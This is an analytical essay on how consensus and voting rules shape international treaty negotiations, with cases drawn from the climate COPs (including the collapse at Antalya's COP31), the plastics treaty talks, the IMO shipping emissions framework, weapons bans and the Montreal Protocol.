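When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if every country carried out its pledge. These figures can't show how much of the fall is due to Paris, because cheaper solar panels and batteries would have lowered emissions anyway. They also can't show whether a voting rule would have done better, since no comparable climate talks have used one.

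Full delivery of the pledges would lower warming by another 0.3 to 0.5°C, but this depends on what governments do at home. Even then, warming would exceed the 1.5°C goal by 0.8 to 1.0°C because countries chose weak pledges. A vote at a COP would not directly change what governments deliver or pledge unless the parties also gave up the right to choose their own targets.

### A fast start and late pledges

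The Paris Agreement was to enter into force thirty days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. China and the United States together produced about 38%, so the rest of the world could have met the threshold without them. Both joined on 3 September 2016. The European Union and several other parties followed, and the agreement passed the threshold on 5 October. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after adoption, while the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years.

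Governments were hurrying to bring the agreement into force partly because of the American election on 8 November, which worked as a hard deadline. A party could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and the notice then took another year to apply. Donald Trump won the election and announced in 2017 that the United States would withdraw. It could not leave until 4 November 2020, and no other country followed it.

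Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, which saved time but made the decision easy to reverse. Biden rejoined in early 2021. Trump took the United States out again in January 2026, and that month he also ordered its withdrawal from the underlying UN climate convention.

The deadlines for pledges have been much less effective. The latest round was due by 10 February 2025, and only 13 of the 195 parties met that date. About 120 had submitted a pledge by the end of COP30 in Belém, Brazil, that November. Many had waited for a UN summit in September or for COP30 itself, where having no pledge would be more embarrassing.

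Pledges submitted on time would not necessarily have been stronger. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Amazon action* (2025) reported that groups of both rich and poor countries in Belém wanted a collective response to the "shortfall in ambition" in the new pledges. The Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries bloc were wary of disturbing the five-year cycle.

### The collapse in Antalya

COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026, with Turkey and Australia sharing the presidency. It had no treaty to finish. The two governments sought a "cover decision", a broad political statement that recent COPs have often adopted, though no rule requires one.

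The first draft had 144 paragraphs and collected what everyone had asked for. According to Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026), the presidency said it was "not intended to reflect consensus". Three days later, with one day left, Carbon Brief's *NEW* (2026) reported that a second draft had only 80 paragraphs. To shorten the text, the presidency had removed two of the things that mattered most to the parties, the mention of fossil fuels and the $120 billion target that developing countries wanted for adapting to climate change.

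The talks ran almost 48 hours past their scheduled end, according to Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that in the final hours the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the text, now called the Antalya Pact. After parties objected, the chair declared that there was no agreement.

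The climate lawyer Farhana Yamin, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026), called this the first time that countries wanting more ambition had actively rejected the lowest common denominator. Single countries had done so before, such as Bolivia in Cancún, but never a bloc of this size. Underdal's "law of the least ambitious programme" assumes that keener states will take whatever the most reluctant one will accept, but in Antalya they preferred to have nothing.

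Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for the pact's failure. They write for the Third World Network, which tends to support developing countries' positions. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact even though it gave them little money. Meena Raman, also of the Network, asked how poor countries were supposed to give up fossil fuels without finance.

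The conference still agreed on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Paul Watkinson, a former EU negotiator, told Carbon Brief that Copenhagen was a different kind of failure because it was the planned end of a negotiating mandate. In Antalya, the presidency had taken a political risk by seeking an optional text, and it failed to get that text agreed.

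The closing date gave reluctant governments little reason to compromise. Under one of the draft rules that the parties apply, unfinished items go automatically onto the next session's agenda, so a party that dislikes a proposal can usually wait a year. Delegates' flights home were a more serious limit. Chatterjee and Kung report that many delegations were already leaving on the Saturday, and that the presidency called the final meeting partly because it feared too few parties would remain to take decisions.

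### Would voting help?

Before COP30, Mads Christensen, the head of Greenpeace International, wrote that the lack of voting was "at the heart" of the talks' paralysis. Christiana Figueres, who ran the UN climate secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, has also suggested majority voting. The news site Grist reported both views in November 2025, along with an argument from Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, that consensus only works when there is a threat of a vote. The treaties on hazardous waste, toxic pesticides and mercury all allow votes, but their members rarely hold them, much as European ministers almost always decide by consensus even when a majority would be enough. Campaigners now want the UN plastics treaty to avoid the climate talks' problem.

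Voting would change some texts. In Glasgow in 2021, China, India and South Africa got the conference to replace a "phaseout" of coal with a "phase down" at the last minute. Under a two-thirds rule, "phaseout" might have survived. But China and India burn most of the world's coal, and losing the vote would not have forced either of them to close a power station.

Depledge replies that COPs now mostly send political signals to governments and investors, so clear wording has value even if nobody has to obey it. That is a fair point, though investors might reasonably discount a signal about coal that the biggest coal users had voted against. Outvoted countries might also leave, most likely those most committed to oil, gas and coal. Depledge supports voting but told Grist that its absence is "not the number one reason" for slow progress.

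Antalya offers a rough test of how voting would change the outcome. At least 33 states objected to the pact: the EU's 27 members, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize. If all 197 states had voted under a two-thirds rule, opponents would have needed 66 votes to block it, so the pact might have passed and the countries that wanted stronger language on fossil fuels would have lost.

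The ambitious side's preferred text might well have failed under a two-thirds rule. According to Chatterjee and Kung, the EU said that 130 countries supported including a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, two short of a two-thirds majority. Chatterjee and Kung dispute that figure and say that more than 100 developing countries did not support the plan. The two counts can't both be right, because together they exceed the number of states, and some governments might have voted differently from their bloc.

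Letting two-thirds of the parties settle any question would also allow developing countries to outvote the donors on climate finance, as the United States and France feared in 1995. Depledge has proposed, as one option, requiring separate majorities of developed and developing countries. That would protect the donors, but it would help the talks reach decisions mainly when a few countries held out against nearly everyone else.

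### Why the rule is so hard to change

In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed writing a voting rule into the convention itself. Parties can amend the convention by a three-quarters majority, so this would avoid the consensus that rule 42 needs. If all 197 states voted, 50 could still block the amendment. Three-quarters of the parties would then have to ratify it, and it would apply only to those that did.

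The proposal never gained enough support. Parties have not discussed it since 2018, and in Antalya they set it aside again on the first day. Three days later Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, asked for a working group on voting options, according to a daily report reproduced in *The COP we need*, a campaigner's blog (Goodfellow, 2026). The Arab Group answered that consensus was "the only way forward". Switzerland's negotiating group, which also includes Mexico, wanted to adopt the draft rules with voting included.

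Panama went further, saying in a letter quoted in *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) that it would object to any decision that did not open a path to simple majority votes when consensus fails. This tactic has a weakness, because a failed COP leaves the present rule in place, which suits the countries Panama was trying to pressure. The parties could not agree on what to do about the agenda item on decision-making, so it passed to the next session.

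On 3 December Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, announced that his secretariat would advise each presidency more closely and do more diplomacy between conferences. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) notes that the changes do not end decision-making by consensus, though Stiell said the UN would support requests for further reform. Petri and Karlas had concluded in 2025 that a move to majority voting was highly unlikely.

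Chairs could do more under the existing rules. Christine Peringer, a professional facilitator who has studied the COPs, suggests that chairs ask isolated objectors to stand aside, as Espinosa in effect made Bolivia do. This requires a confident chair and few objectors, so it would have been of little use in Antalya, where the objectors included the whole European Union.

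## When to move talks out of a blocked forum

When the Belém climate conference ended in November 2025, Colombia and the Netherlands announced a separate conference for countries that wanted to move away from fossil fuels. Bryce's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* (2026) links this step to wider frustration with consensus. Governments that cannot overcome a veto by persuasion have three main options:

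- They can call a vote in the same forum, if its rules allow one. Every state stays in the room, but those that lose may refuse to join the treaty.
- They can take the text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. This is quick once a complete text exists, but the Assembly is a poor place to renegotiate one.
- They can start a new conference with its own rules. They can then keep the text strong, but the states that cause most of the problem may not attend.

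A credible plan to leave can also help the stalled talks. Suppose a holdout loses nothing while the deadlock lasts, loses 3 under a compromise text, and loses 5 if the others make a treaty without it. It is better off accepting the compromise if it thinks the others are more than 60% likely to go ahead alone.

### Four weapons treaties that got around a veto

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The members, who now also hold talks on autonomous weapons, agreed in May 1996 to tighten limits on landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban that nobody had yet negotiated.

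Delegates finished the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for changes, including an exception for mines in Korea. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked adoption while it held out for the exception.

Norway did the same ten years later for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode until a civilian disturbs them. In November 2006, the members of the 1980 convention declined to negotiate a ban, so Norway began separate talks the next February.

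Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, took it to the General Assembly after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference on 28 March 2013. Five days later, the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. For the nuclear weapons ban, the Assembly called a conference that could vote from the start, and the nuclear powers boycotted it.

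| Treaty | Time from launch to adoption | How states adopted it | In force | What members must do | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, 1997 | 11 months | Without a vote, though two-thirds could have decided | March 1999 | Stop all use, destroy stocks in 4 years, clear mined land in 10 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | 15 months | Without a vote, though two-thirds could have decided | August 2010 | Stop all use, destroy stocks in 8 years, clear land in 10 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
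| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 3 years 4 months | Assembly vote after consensus failed | December 2014 | Assess exports and refuse some of them | United States, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Under 7 months | 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention | January 2021 | Never have, use, threaten to use or host nuclear weapons | All nine nuclear-armed states |

States negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions bans quickly largely because they mostly agreed on the goal before they began. The Arms Trade Treaty took longer because nearly every large exporter took part, and it also requires less. Each government judges its own exports, and two members, Britain and France, kept selling weapons to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen.

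The nuclear ban has the strictest terms of the four, but it probably required the least change from its members, because none of them had nuclear weapons when they joined. The landmine ban required more of its members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

Moving a text to the UN General Assembly does not help if the text itself contains a veto. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in Geneva, and Australia took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But India is one of the states that must all ratify the treaty before it can take effect, so India can still block it.

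### What the countries outside did

Campaigners for these treaties argue that a ban makes a weapon shameful, so that even governments that haven't joined become reluctant to use it. Landmines provide the best evidence. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped after 1997. The United States laid almost none in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and China reported destroying much of its stockpile. In the years just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, only a few governments, such as Myanmar's, were still laying mines.

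Cluster munitions are a smaller example. The last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them and mentioned the political climate. Some investors had already refused to hold shares in companies that made them. Even the nuclear ban seems to have bothered governments that dismissed it, since the United States wrote to the treaty's members in 2020 urging them to withdraw.

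But some of this restraint began before the treaties. Congress stopped American landmine exports in 1992, five years before the ban. Many armies also already considered landmines of limited use, so their governments' decisions to stop using them are weak evidence of the force of stigma.

The war in Ukraine is a harder test. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines there and has used cluster munitions since the first days of the invasion. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine because ordinary artillery shells were running short. Several allies that had joined the cluster munitions ban expressed discomfort, but the deliveries went ahead. After a decision in late 2024, the United States also sent antipersonnel mines, although Ukraine was a member of the landmine ban.

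The nuclear ban has had even less visible effect on the countries that have nuclear weapons. All nine have kept them, and China is quickly enlarging its arsenal. Stigma appears to matter most when a weapon has substitutes and the government feels fairly safe.

Outsiders may also offer a weaker rule in the old forum. In 2011 the United States and others proposed adding a protocol on cluster munitions to the 1980 convention. It would have banned only munitions made before 1980, but it would have applied to countries that had refused the full ban. The American government said the protocol would have covered more than two million of its own weapons. About fifty states, most of them supporters of the full ban, blocked it because they thought it would legitimise newer models. They used the same veto that Norway had bypassed in 2007, and may have given up a real reduction in stockpiles to protect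 the principle of a full ban.

### The members that left

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left the landmine ban in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and said they needed every available means of defence.

Finland and Poland had joined the landmine ban only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed much less likely. This suggests that some governments joined because they felt safe, and that the treaty did little to keep them in once they no longer felt safe. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, but it led the campaigns for both bans.

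The departing governments followed the legal procedure of giving notice and waiting six months, which suggests they thought the treaty meant something. The treaty does not let a country leave during a war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead. Some other members say the treaty does not allow that either.

### Plastics: a vote that nobody called

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly launched talks on a treaty to end plastic pollution. The talks were meant to produce a finished text by the end of 2024, a target that IKHAPP's *A global plastic treaty in the making* called highly ambitious. Delegates were already arguing about voting in mid-2022, when they failed to settle the draft rule on voting rights at a preparatory meeting in Dakar, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 May* (2023).

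The plastics treaty negotiators provisionally used rules modelled on those of the mercury treaty. Rule 38.1 allowed a two-thirds vote on substantive matters once every effort at consensus had failed. Down To Earth's *Slow progress on treaty to end global plastic pollution* reports that India wanted this rule in square brackets, which would have made it unusable.

The dispute took up two of the five days of the Paris session in May 2023. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, China, Brazil and Iran, said it would not continue until the rule was in brackets. Informal talks ended at one in the morning on the third day with a statement that countries had differing views, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 31 May 2023* (2023). Anyone who invoked the rule would have to recall this lack of agreement.

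Observers disagree about how the statement affected the voting rule. Bryce describes the rule as effectively bracketed, as in the climate talks. Løvold argues in *The Consensus Syndrome* that it remains in force and that delegates have simply been afraid to use it. In practice, a government that called for a vote would first have to win an argument about whether voting was allowed.

Delegates then negotiated as if every state had a veto. Most wanted the treaty to cover the full life of plastic, including how much the world produces. At the third session, in Nairobi in November 2023, a group of petrochemical producers organised to limit it to waste management. At the Busan session a year later, which was supposed to be the last, ninety-four countries declared that they were ready to phase out the most harmful plastic products and chemicals, and Panama's negotiator told the opponents to "get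 out of the way". Nobody called a vote, and the session ended without a treaty.

Governments tried again in Geneva in August 2025. The day before the session was due to end, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, issued a draft with no limits on production and nothing on harmful chemicals. Mexico's lead negotiator called it "an empty shell", and delegates rejected it. Close to midnight on the last day, the chair opened a plenary meeting and adjourned it after 31 seconds because no new text was ready. The talks ended without agreement after 5 a.m. the next day, and the chair resigned two months later.

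The delegates did vote on his successor as chair. OceanCare's *Plastics Treaty Negotiations* (2026) reports that they elected Julio Cordano of Chile in February 2026, with 63% of the votes, after a seven-hour meeting. The post had been empty for 123 days. So delegates can use a ballot when they have no other way forward, although 63% would not have been enough to adopt a treaty.

Cordano has since met delegation heads informally. In October he told reporters that a deal was possible at the next formal session, in Nairobi in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). His latest working paper includes wording that delegates could use to leave plastic production out of the treaty. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that about 100 countries want the treaty to address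 production growth, while the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit. The European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that covers only waste.

Environmental groups strongly criticised the paper, and Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* notes that it will probably be the basis for the Nairobi talks. The negotiators are already two years past their original target, and the text has moved towards the positions of the states least willing to compromise.

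### Would a vote have brought in the producers?

The majority would not necessarily have won a vote. If all 184 countries in the talks had voted, the limits on production would have needed 123 votes, and only about 100 countries supported them. But if 34 countries had abstained, the text could have passed with 100 votes in favour and 50 against. The result would have depended on how many governments disliked the limits but did not care enough to oppose them.

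Winning a vote would probably not have persuaded the main producers to join. China makes more plastic than any other country and wanted the voting rule in brackets. Saudi Arabia and the United States had rejected any limits on production. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance told Bryce that the United States would refuse to sign a treaty it found too ambitious, as it has done before.

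David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, thinks a usable voting rule would have brought an agreement "very, very much closer", because states negotiate more seriously when they might lose. The European record supports this, at least where outvoted states are bound by the result. Alexandra Harrington, who chairs a task force on plastic at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, argues more modestly that an early fight for voting would have shown which countries intended to join any treaty. The others could then have stopped weakening the text for those that did not.

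How much a treaty without the producers could achieve depends on what it regulates. Suppose its members make 40 of the world's 100 units of plastic and buy 60. If they cut their production by a quarter, they remove 10 units, but factories elsewhere can replace most of them. If they ban a quarter of the plastic products they buy, they remove 15 units from their markets, wherever they were made. Some of those products would be sold elsewhere, but exporters would have a reason to change what they make. A majority that expects the producers to stay out should therefore focus more on rules for products and chemicals than on production limits.

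The majority could also leave the UN talks, but Felix Wertli, Switzerland's lead negotiator, sees little interest in doing so. He suggests adopting some measures under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which allows votes. This would be easier than creating a new treaty, though a waste convention is an awkward fit for regulating the amount of plastic that factories produce.

### Shipping: a vote that could bind a whole industry

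Shortly before the Geneva session, Løvold pointed to shipping as proof that environmental negotiators could win by voting. In April 2025 a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had approved a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions by 63 votes to 16. Ships produce about 3% of the world's emissions.

Under the plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, ships would have to use steadily cleaner fuel or pay. Those that missed the easier of two targets would pay $380 for each tonne of excess emissions, and those that missed only the harder one would pay $100. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, reports that the European Union, China, India and Brazil voted in favour. Saudi Arabia, which had called the vote, was on the losing side. The United States had walked out earlier in the week. Another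 25 countries abstained, including Pacific islands that had wanted a charge on all emissions.

The vote mattered more than one at a treaty conference because an amendment to IMO rules can bind a government without its explicit consent. The framework would amend an existing convention on pollution from ships. According to the IMO, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt such an amendment. It then takes effect after 16 months unless, in the first ten, a third of the parties object, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage do. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, the amendment binds every party that has not formally objected.

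The parties to this part of the convention have over 97% of the world's merchant tonnage. Even an objector's ships would have trouble avoiding the rules, because ports can inspect foreign vessels and the convention bars members from treating non-members' ships more favourably. The opponents therefore had to block adoption itself.

They did so in October 2025. The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* lists the penalties the American government threatened against countries supporting the plan, including extra port fees, visa restrictions on crews and sanctions on individual officials. According to Lloyd's List, the United States also asked the committee to replace tacit acceptance with a rule requiring two-thirds of governments to confirm in writing. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, considers this dispute crucial in *The what, why and what's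 next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). The text set fixed starting dates, which would have made little sense if nobody knew when the rules would take effect.

The committee never voted on either question. Singapore had raised the idea of adjourning for a year, and Saudi Arabia called a vote on it. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework* describes unprecedented lobbying and shifting positions. China and India, which had voted for the plan in April, supported the delay. Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus had also voted for the plan, but this time they abstained.

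The plan would probably have failed if the committee had voted on it that day. With the same 106 countries voting, at least 22 of the 57 that wanted a delay would have had to support adoption to reach two-thirds. Only parties to that part of the convention can vote on an amendment, so the eligible voters would have been somewhat different. But adjournment was an easier choice for a worried government because it could avoid American penalties without formally opposing the plan.

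Supporters had a year to rebuild their majority. In May 2026 the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, declared the talks "back on track", and the committee tentatively scheduled the adoption meeting to resume on 4 December. The plan survived the September round largely intact, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026). But a working group in November ended without an agreed text, and several delegations now argued that the convention could not require payments at all. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that the organisation used the day reserved for adoption for ordinary negotiations instead.

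Governments left London with an outline for a weaker plan. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the plan starts with one target instead of two and does not specify how strict it will be. Companies that miss the target could invest in cleaner shipping projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into a common fund. Ships would have to comply from 2030, two years later than planned. Tonga warned that the outline postponed the main disputes to the next session, in April 2027.

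Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue would make it harder to agree on the guidelines and checks the plan needs (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). His concern is reasonable because national officials have to enforce the rules in ports. But the World Resources Institute, in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), blames a handful of countries for the failure and says most still backed the core design. The majority lost its best means of limiting those countries' demands when it gave up the vote.

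### When moving makes sense

The supporters of shipping rules had a more favorable voting procedure than most treaty negotiators have, but it did not protect them from a powerful government that could punish individual countries for their votes. Moving to a new forum would not have protected them either. Before calling a vote, a majority needs to know whether its members will still vote together under pressure, and it may have to promise help to those most exposed to retaliation.

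A vote in the existing forum is usually worth trying first if the rules allow it and there are few opponents. The UN General Assembly is the natural next step when a finished text has nearly everyone's support, as the Arms Trade Treaty did. Going to the Assembly would have done little for the plastics negotiators in Geneva, because they had no text that most of them wanted.

Starting a new conference is slower and loses more members, so it should offer something the old forum cannot. The landmine ban did, because a country that clears its minefields protects its own people whether or not Russia joins. Moving is also easier when the subject is not part of a package deal, because states that leave a package may lose concessions on other subjects.

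The outsiders' response also matters. They can join later if the text allows for it, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. They can also take over the business that members give up. Members can limit this if they control something the outsiders need, such as ports for shipping companies or customers for plastic manufacturers.

When a single outsider could cause most of the harm, moving the talks is worthwhile only if it gives members a realistic way to change that outsider's behaviour, or if the old talks are so unlikely to change it that members lose nothing by leaving.

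## How to write the rules for starting and tightening a treaty: the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The cut was too small to solve the problem and was not due in full until 1998. But the treaty had rules that made its limits easy to tighten and made staying out costly. Developed countries had to stop using these chemicals almost entirely by 1996, and every country has since joined the treaty.

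### A deadlock over what to count

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used to cool fridges, make foam and clean computer chips. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening over Antarctica every spring. That year governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research but not to cuts. They began formal talks on cuts in December 1986 and finished nine months later.

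The talks were quick partly because few governments had to agree. Industrialised countries accounted for about 90% of consumption and almost all production, according to Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the limits for the United States. In his recollections on the website of ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, he also describes developing countries as practically absent, although several signed the treaty the day it was adopted. Most of the bargaining was between the United States and the European Community.

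They disagreed about what the treaty should limit. The Europeans wanted to limit production. The Americans and most others wanted to limit consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Europe exported about 40% of what it made, so the choice mattered a great deal. Suppose Europe makes 100 units a year, uses 60 and exports 40, and the treaty requires a 50% cut:

| What the treaty halves | Europe can make | Europe can use | Europe can export |
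|---|---|---|---|
| Production only | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Consumption only | 70 or more | 30 | 40 or more |
| Both | 50 | 30 | 20 |

If the treaty limited only production, Europe could serve its own users first, so they would lose a sixth of their supply while Europe's foreign customers would lose all of theirs. If it limited only consumption, European factories could keep exporting as much as before to anyone still allowed to buy. Limiting both would spread the cut evenly.

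Reinstein says he and a European official settled on limiting both over dinner. Their instructions were to hold out for opposite positions, so neither could propose the compromise, and they got a Swedish delegate to do it. The Europeans accepted it fairly easily, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held out until the final week in Montreal, when Reinstein pushed it through over the agency's objections. This is one American's account, and it gets at least one date wrong, placing the 50% cut in 1992. But the account fits the evidence that delegates under instructions need time, because governments took months to accept what two negotiators had worked out in an evening.

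The final text also accommodated particular countries. Members could transfer some production to one another, so that companies could close whole factories instead of running all of them below capacity. A country could count factories it was already building, which suited the Soviet Union. Developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

### An American court date

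While these talks went on, the American government also had a deadline at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs. According to *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, a set of State Department legal memos (Colson and Kennedy, 1987), a judge approved a settlement in May 1986 that required the agency to make a final decision by 1 November 1987, about six weeks after the Montreal conference.

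The order required a decision but not regulation, but the lawyers thought a decision not to regulate would probably not survive a challenge, because the record already contained statements that continued CFC use put the ozone layer at serious risk. American companies therefore had to expect rules at home with or without a treaty. A treaty would at least put their foreign competitors under similar limits.

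This deadline was harder than one the negotiators had set themselves, but it was not very hard, because the American government was a party to the lawsuit and could ask the judge for more time. By June 1987, the date for the final decision had already moved to 1 August 1988. The Montreal conference still finished in September 1987, so the original date was probably not decisive.

The court date also put pressure mostly on the side that already wanted controls. If the talks had failed, new American rules would have restricted American companies but not European ones. The court date helps explain why the United States wanted a treaty soon, but not why Europe accepted one.

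### A starting date with conditions

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the treaty with a list of ratifications. Article 16 set a starting date of 1 January 1989, provided that the Vienna Convention was in force and at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified the treaty by then. If governments missed the date, the treaty would start ninety days after they met the conditions.

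The share of consumption mattered much more than the number of states. Eleven small countries could not bring the treaty into force, and no small country could delay it, because blocking it required states that together accounted for more than a third of the world's consumption. Only the United States and the European Community came close to that share on their own.

By the end of November 1988, sixteen states had joined, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. Another thirteen states and the European Community followed in the second half of December, with the Community and seven of its members all joining on the 16th. The treaty took effect on time, less than sixteen months after its adoption.

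Governments also rushed to ratify the chemical weapons treaty before it took effect. A state that missed either treaty's date would have lost fairly little, since it could still join later. But the ozone treaty's date depended on enough large consumers ratifying, so a late government also risked delaying the treaty for everyone else.

### The treaty that needs 44 particular states

The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but thirty years after its adoption it is still not in force, because nine of the 44 are not among them. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

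The negotiators chose this rule because Russia, China and Britain did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. A country that gives up nuclear tests may feel less safe if even one rival keeps testing. With CFCs, each country's emissions added to the total, so a treaty covering two-thirds of consumption could do a lot of good while the other countries decided whether to join.

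A lower threshold of three-quarters, or 33 of the 44 required states, would have brought the test ban into force without the United States, China or India. Before Russia withdrew its ratification, 36 had ratified. But Russia might have refused to ratify under that rule. If the treaty has not entered into force after three years, its supporters can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement that the remaining states ratify.

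Even so, the treaty has a working network of monitoring stations, and North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025. The strict threshold has not made the agreement worthless, though many governments had their own reasons to stop testing.

### What happens when people choose the threshold

Nearly all environmental treaties need a minimum number of members before they take effect. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested experimentally how well such a rule works when players vote on the minimum themselves. In theory, they should choose the coalition size that is best for the group, and that coalition should then form.

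The rule worked very well when the best result required every player to join. When the best result required only some of them to join, players often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have benefited their members, probably because they resented those who would gain without contributing.

Suppose five countries can each gain 6 from a project that needs three of them to pay 4 each. The three that pay each net 2, and the other two each get 6. A country that cared only about its own gain would accept 2 over nothing. But a country may refuse because it considers the arrangement unfair, or because it hopes to be one of the two that don't pay. Dannenberg and colleagues found similar resentment among players whose partners stayed out.

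The laboratory result seems to favour strict thresholds like the test ban's, but the players in the experiment all stood to gain from cooperating, and none had a rival whose weapons they feared. Requiring everyone to join removes the temptation to free-ride, but it doesn't help when a state prefers to have no treaty.

The ozone treaty's two-thirds threshold allowed free-riding, which the experiment suggests could have discouraged governments from joining. The negotiators responded by making it less profitable to stay out.

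### Making outsiders pay

Reinstein worried about countries like South Korea, which made refrigerators for export. In the late 1980s the substitutes for CFCs were more expensive and slightly less efficient, so a fridge built with them needed thicker walls. If South Korea stayed out of the protocol, its manufacturers could keep using CFCs and undercut companies in member states.

Article 4 of the treaty dealt with this in stages:

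- Within a year of the start, members had to ban imports of the chemicals themselves from non-members.
- Within three years, they had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as fridges, and then ban those imports too. Members could object to the list.
- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics.

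The treaty also discouraged sales to non-members. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract CFCs exported to non-members when calculating its own consumption, so those exports counted toward its consumption limit. A non-member could be exempted from the trade limits if it showed that it was obeying the same controls. According to Reinstein, only Colombia did this.

These limits work better as the treaty grows. Suppose a country saves 6 a year by staying out and earns 20 a year from exporting fridges. If members buy a fifth of those exports, a ban would reduce its earnings by 4, so it stays out. If they buy two-thirds, it would lose about 13, so it is better off joining. The threshold for starting the treaty therefore helped the trade limits work, because countries with large markets would be members from the first day.

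*Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* (Brandi, Morin and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in 647 environmental treaties. On average, each additional type of trade restriction was associated with about 15% more countries joining after the treaty started and about 23% more amendments. The link with amendments appeared only in treaties with a formal amendment procedure. Provisions that encouraged trade had no clear effect.

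These are associations, and treaties that restrict trade may differ from the rest in other ways. Brandi and colleagues note that an earlier study by Beron and others disputes that trade limits attracted members to the ozone treaty. Reinstein says members never had to impose these limits, which could mean that the threat worked or that countries had other reasons to join.

Money was one of those other reasons. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both were large potential users of CFCs and had held back until then, so the trade limits alone had evidently not been enough. This fits the finding by Bernauer and colleagues that aid is associated with much higher membership.

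### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

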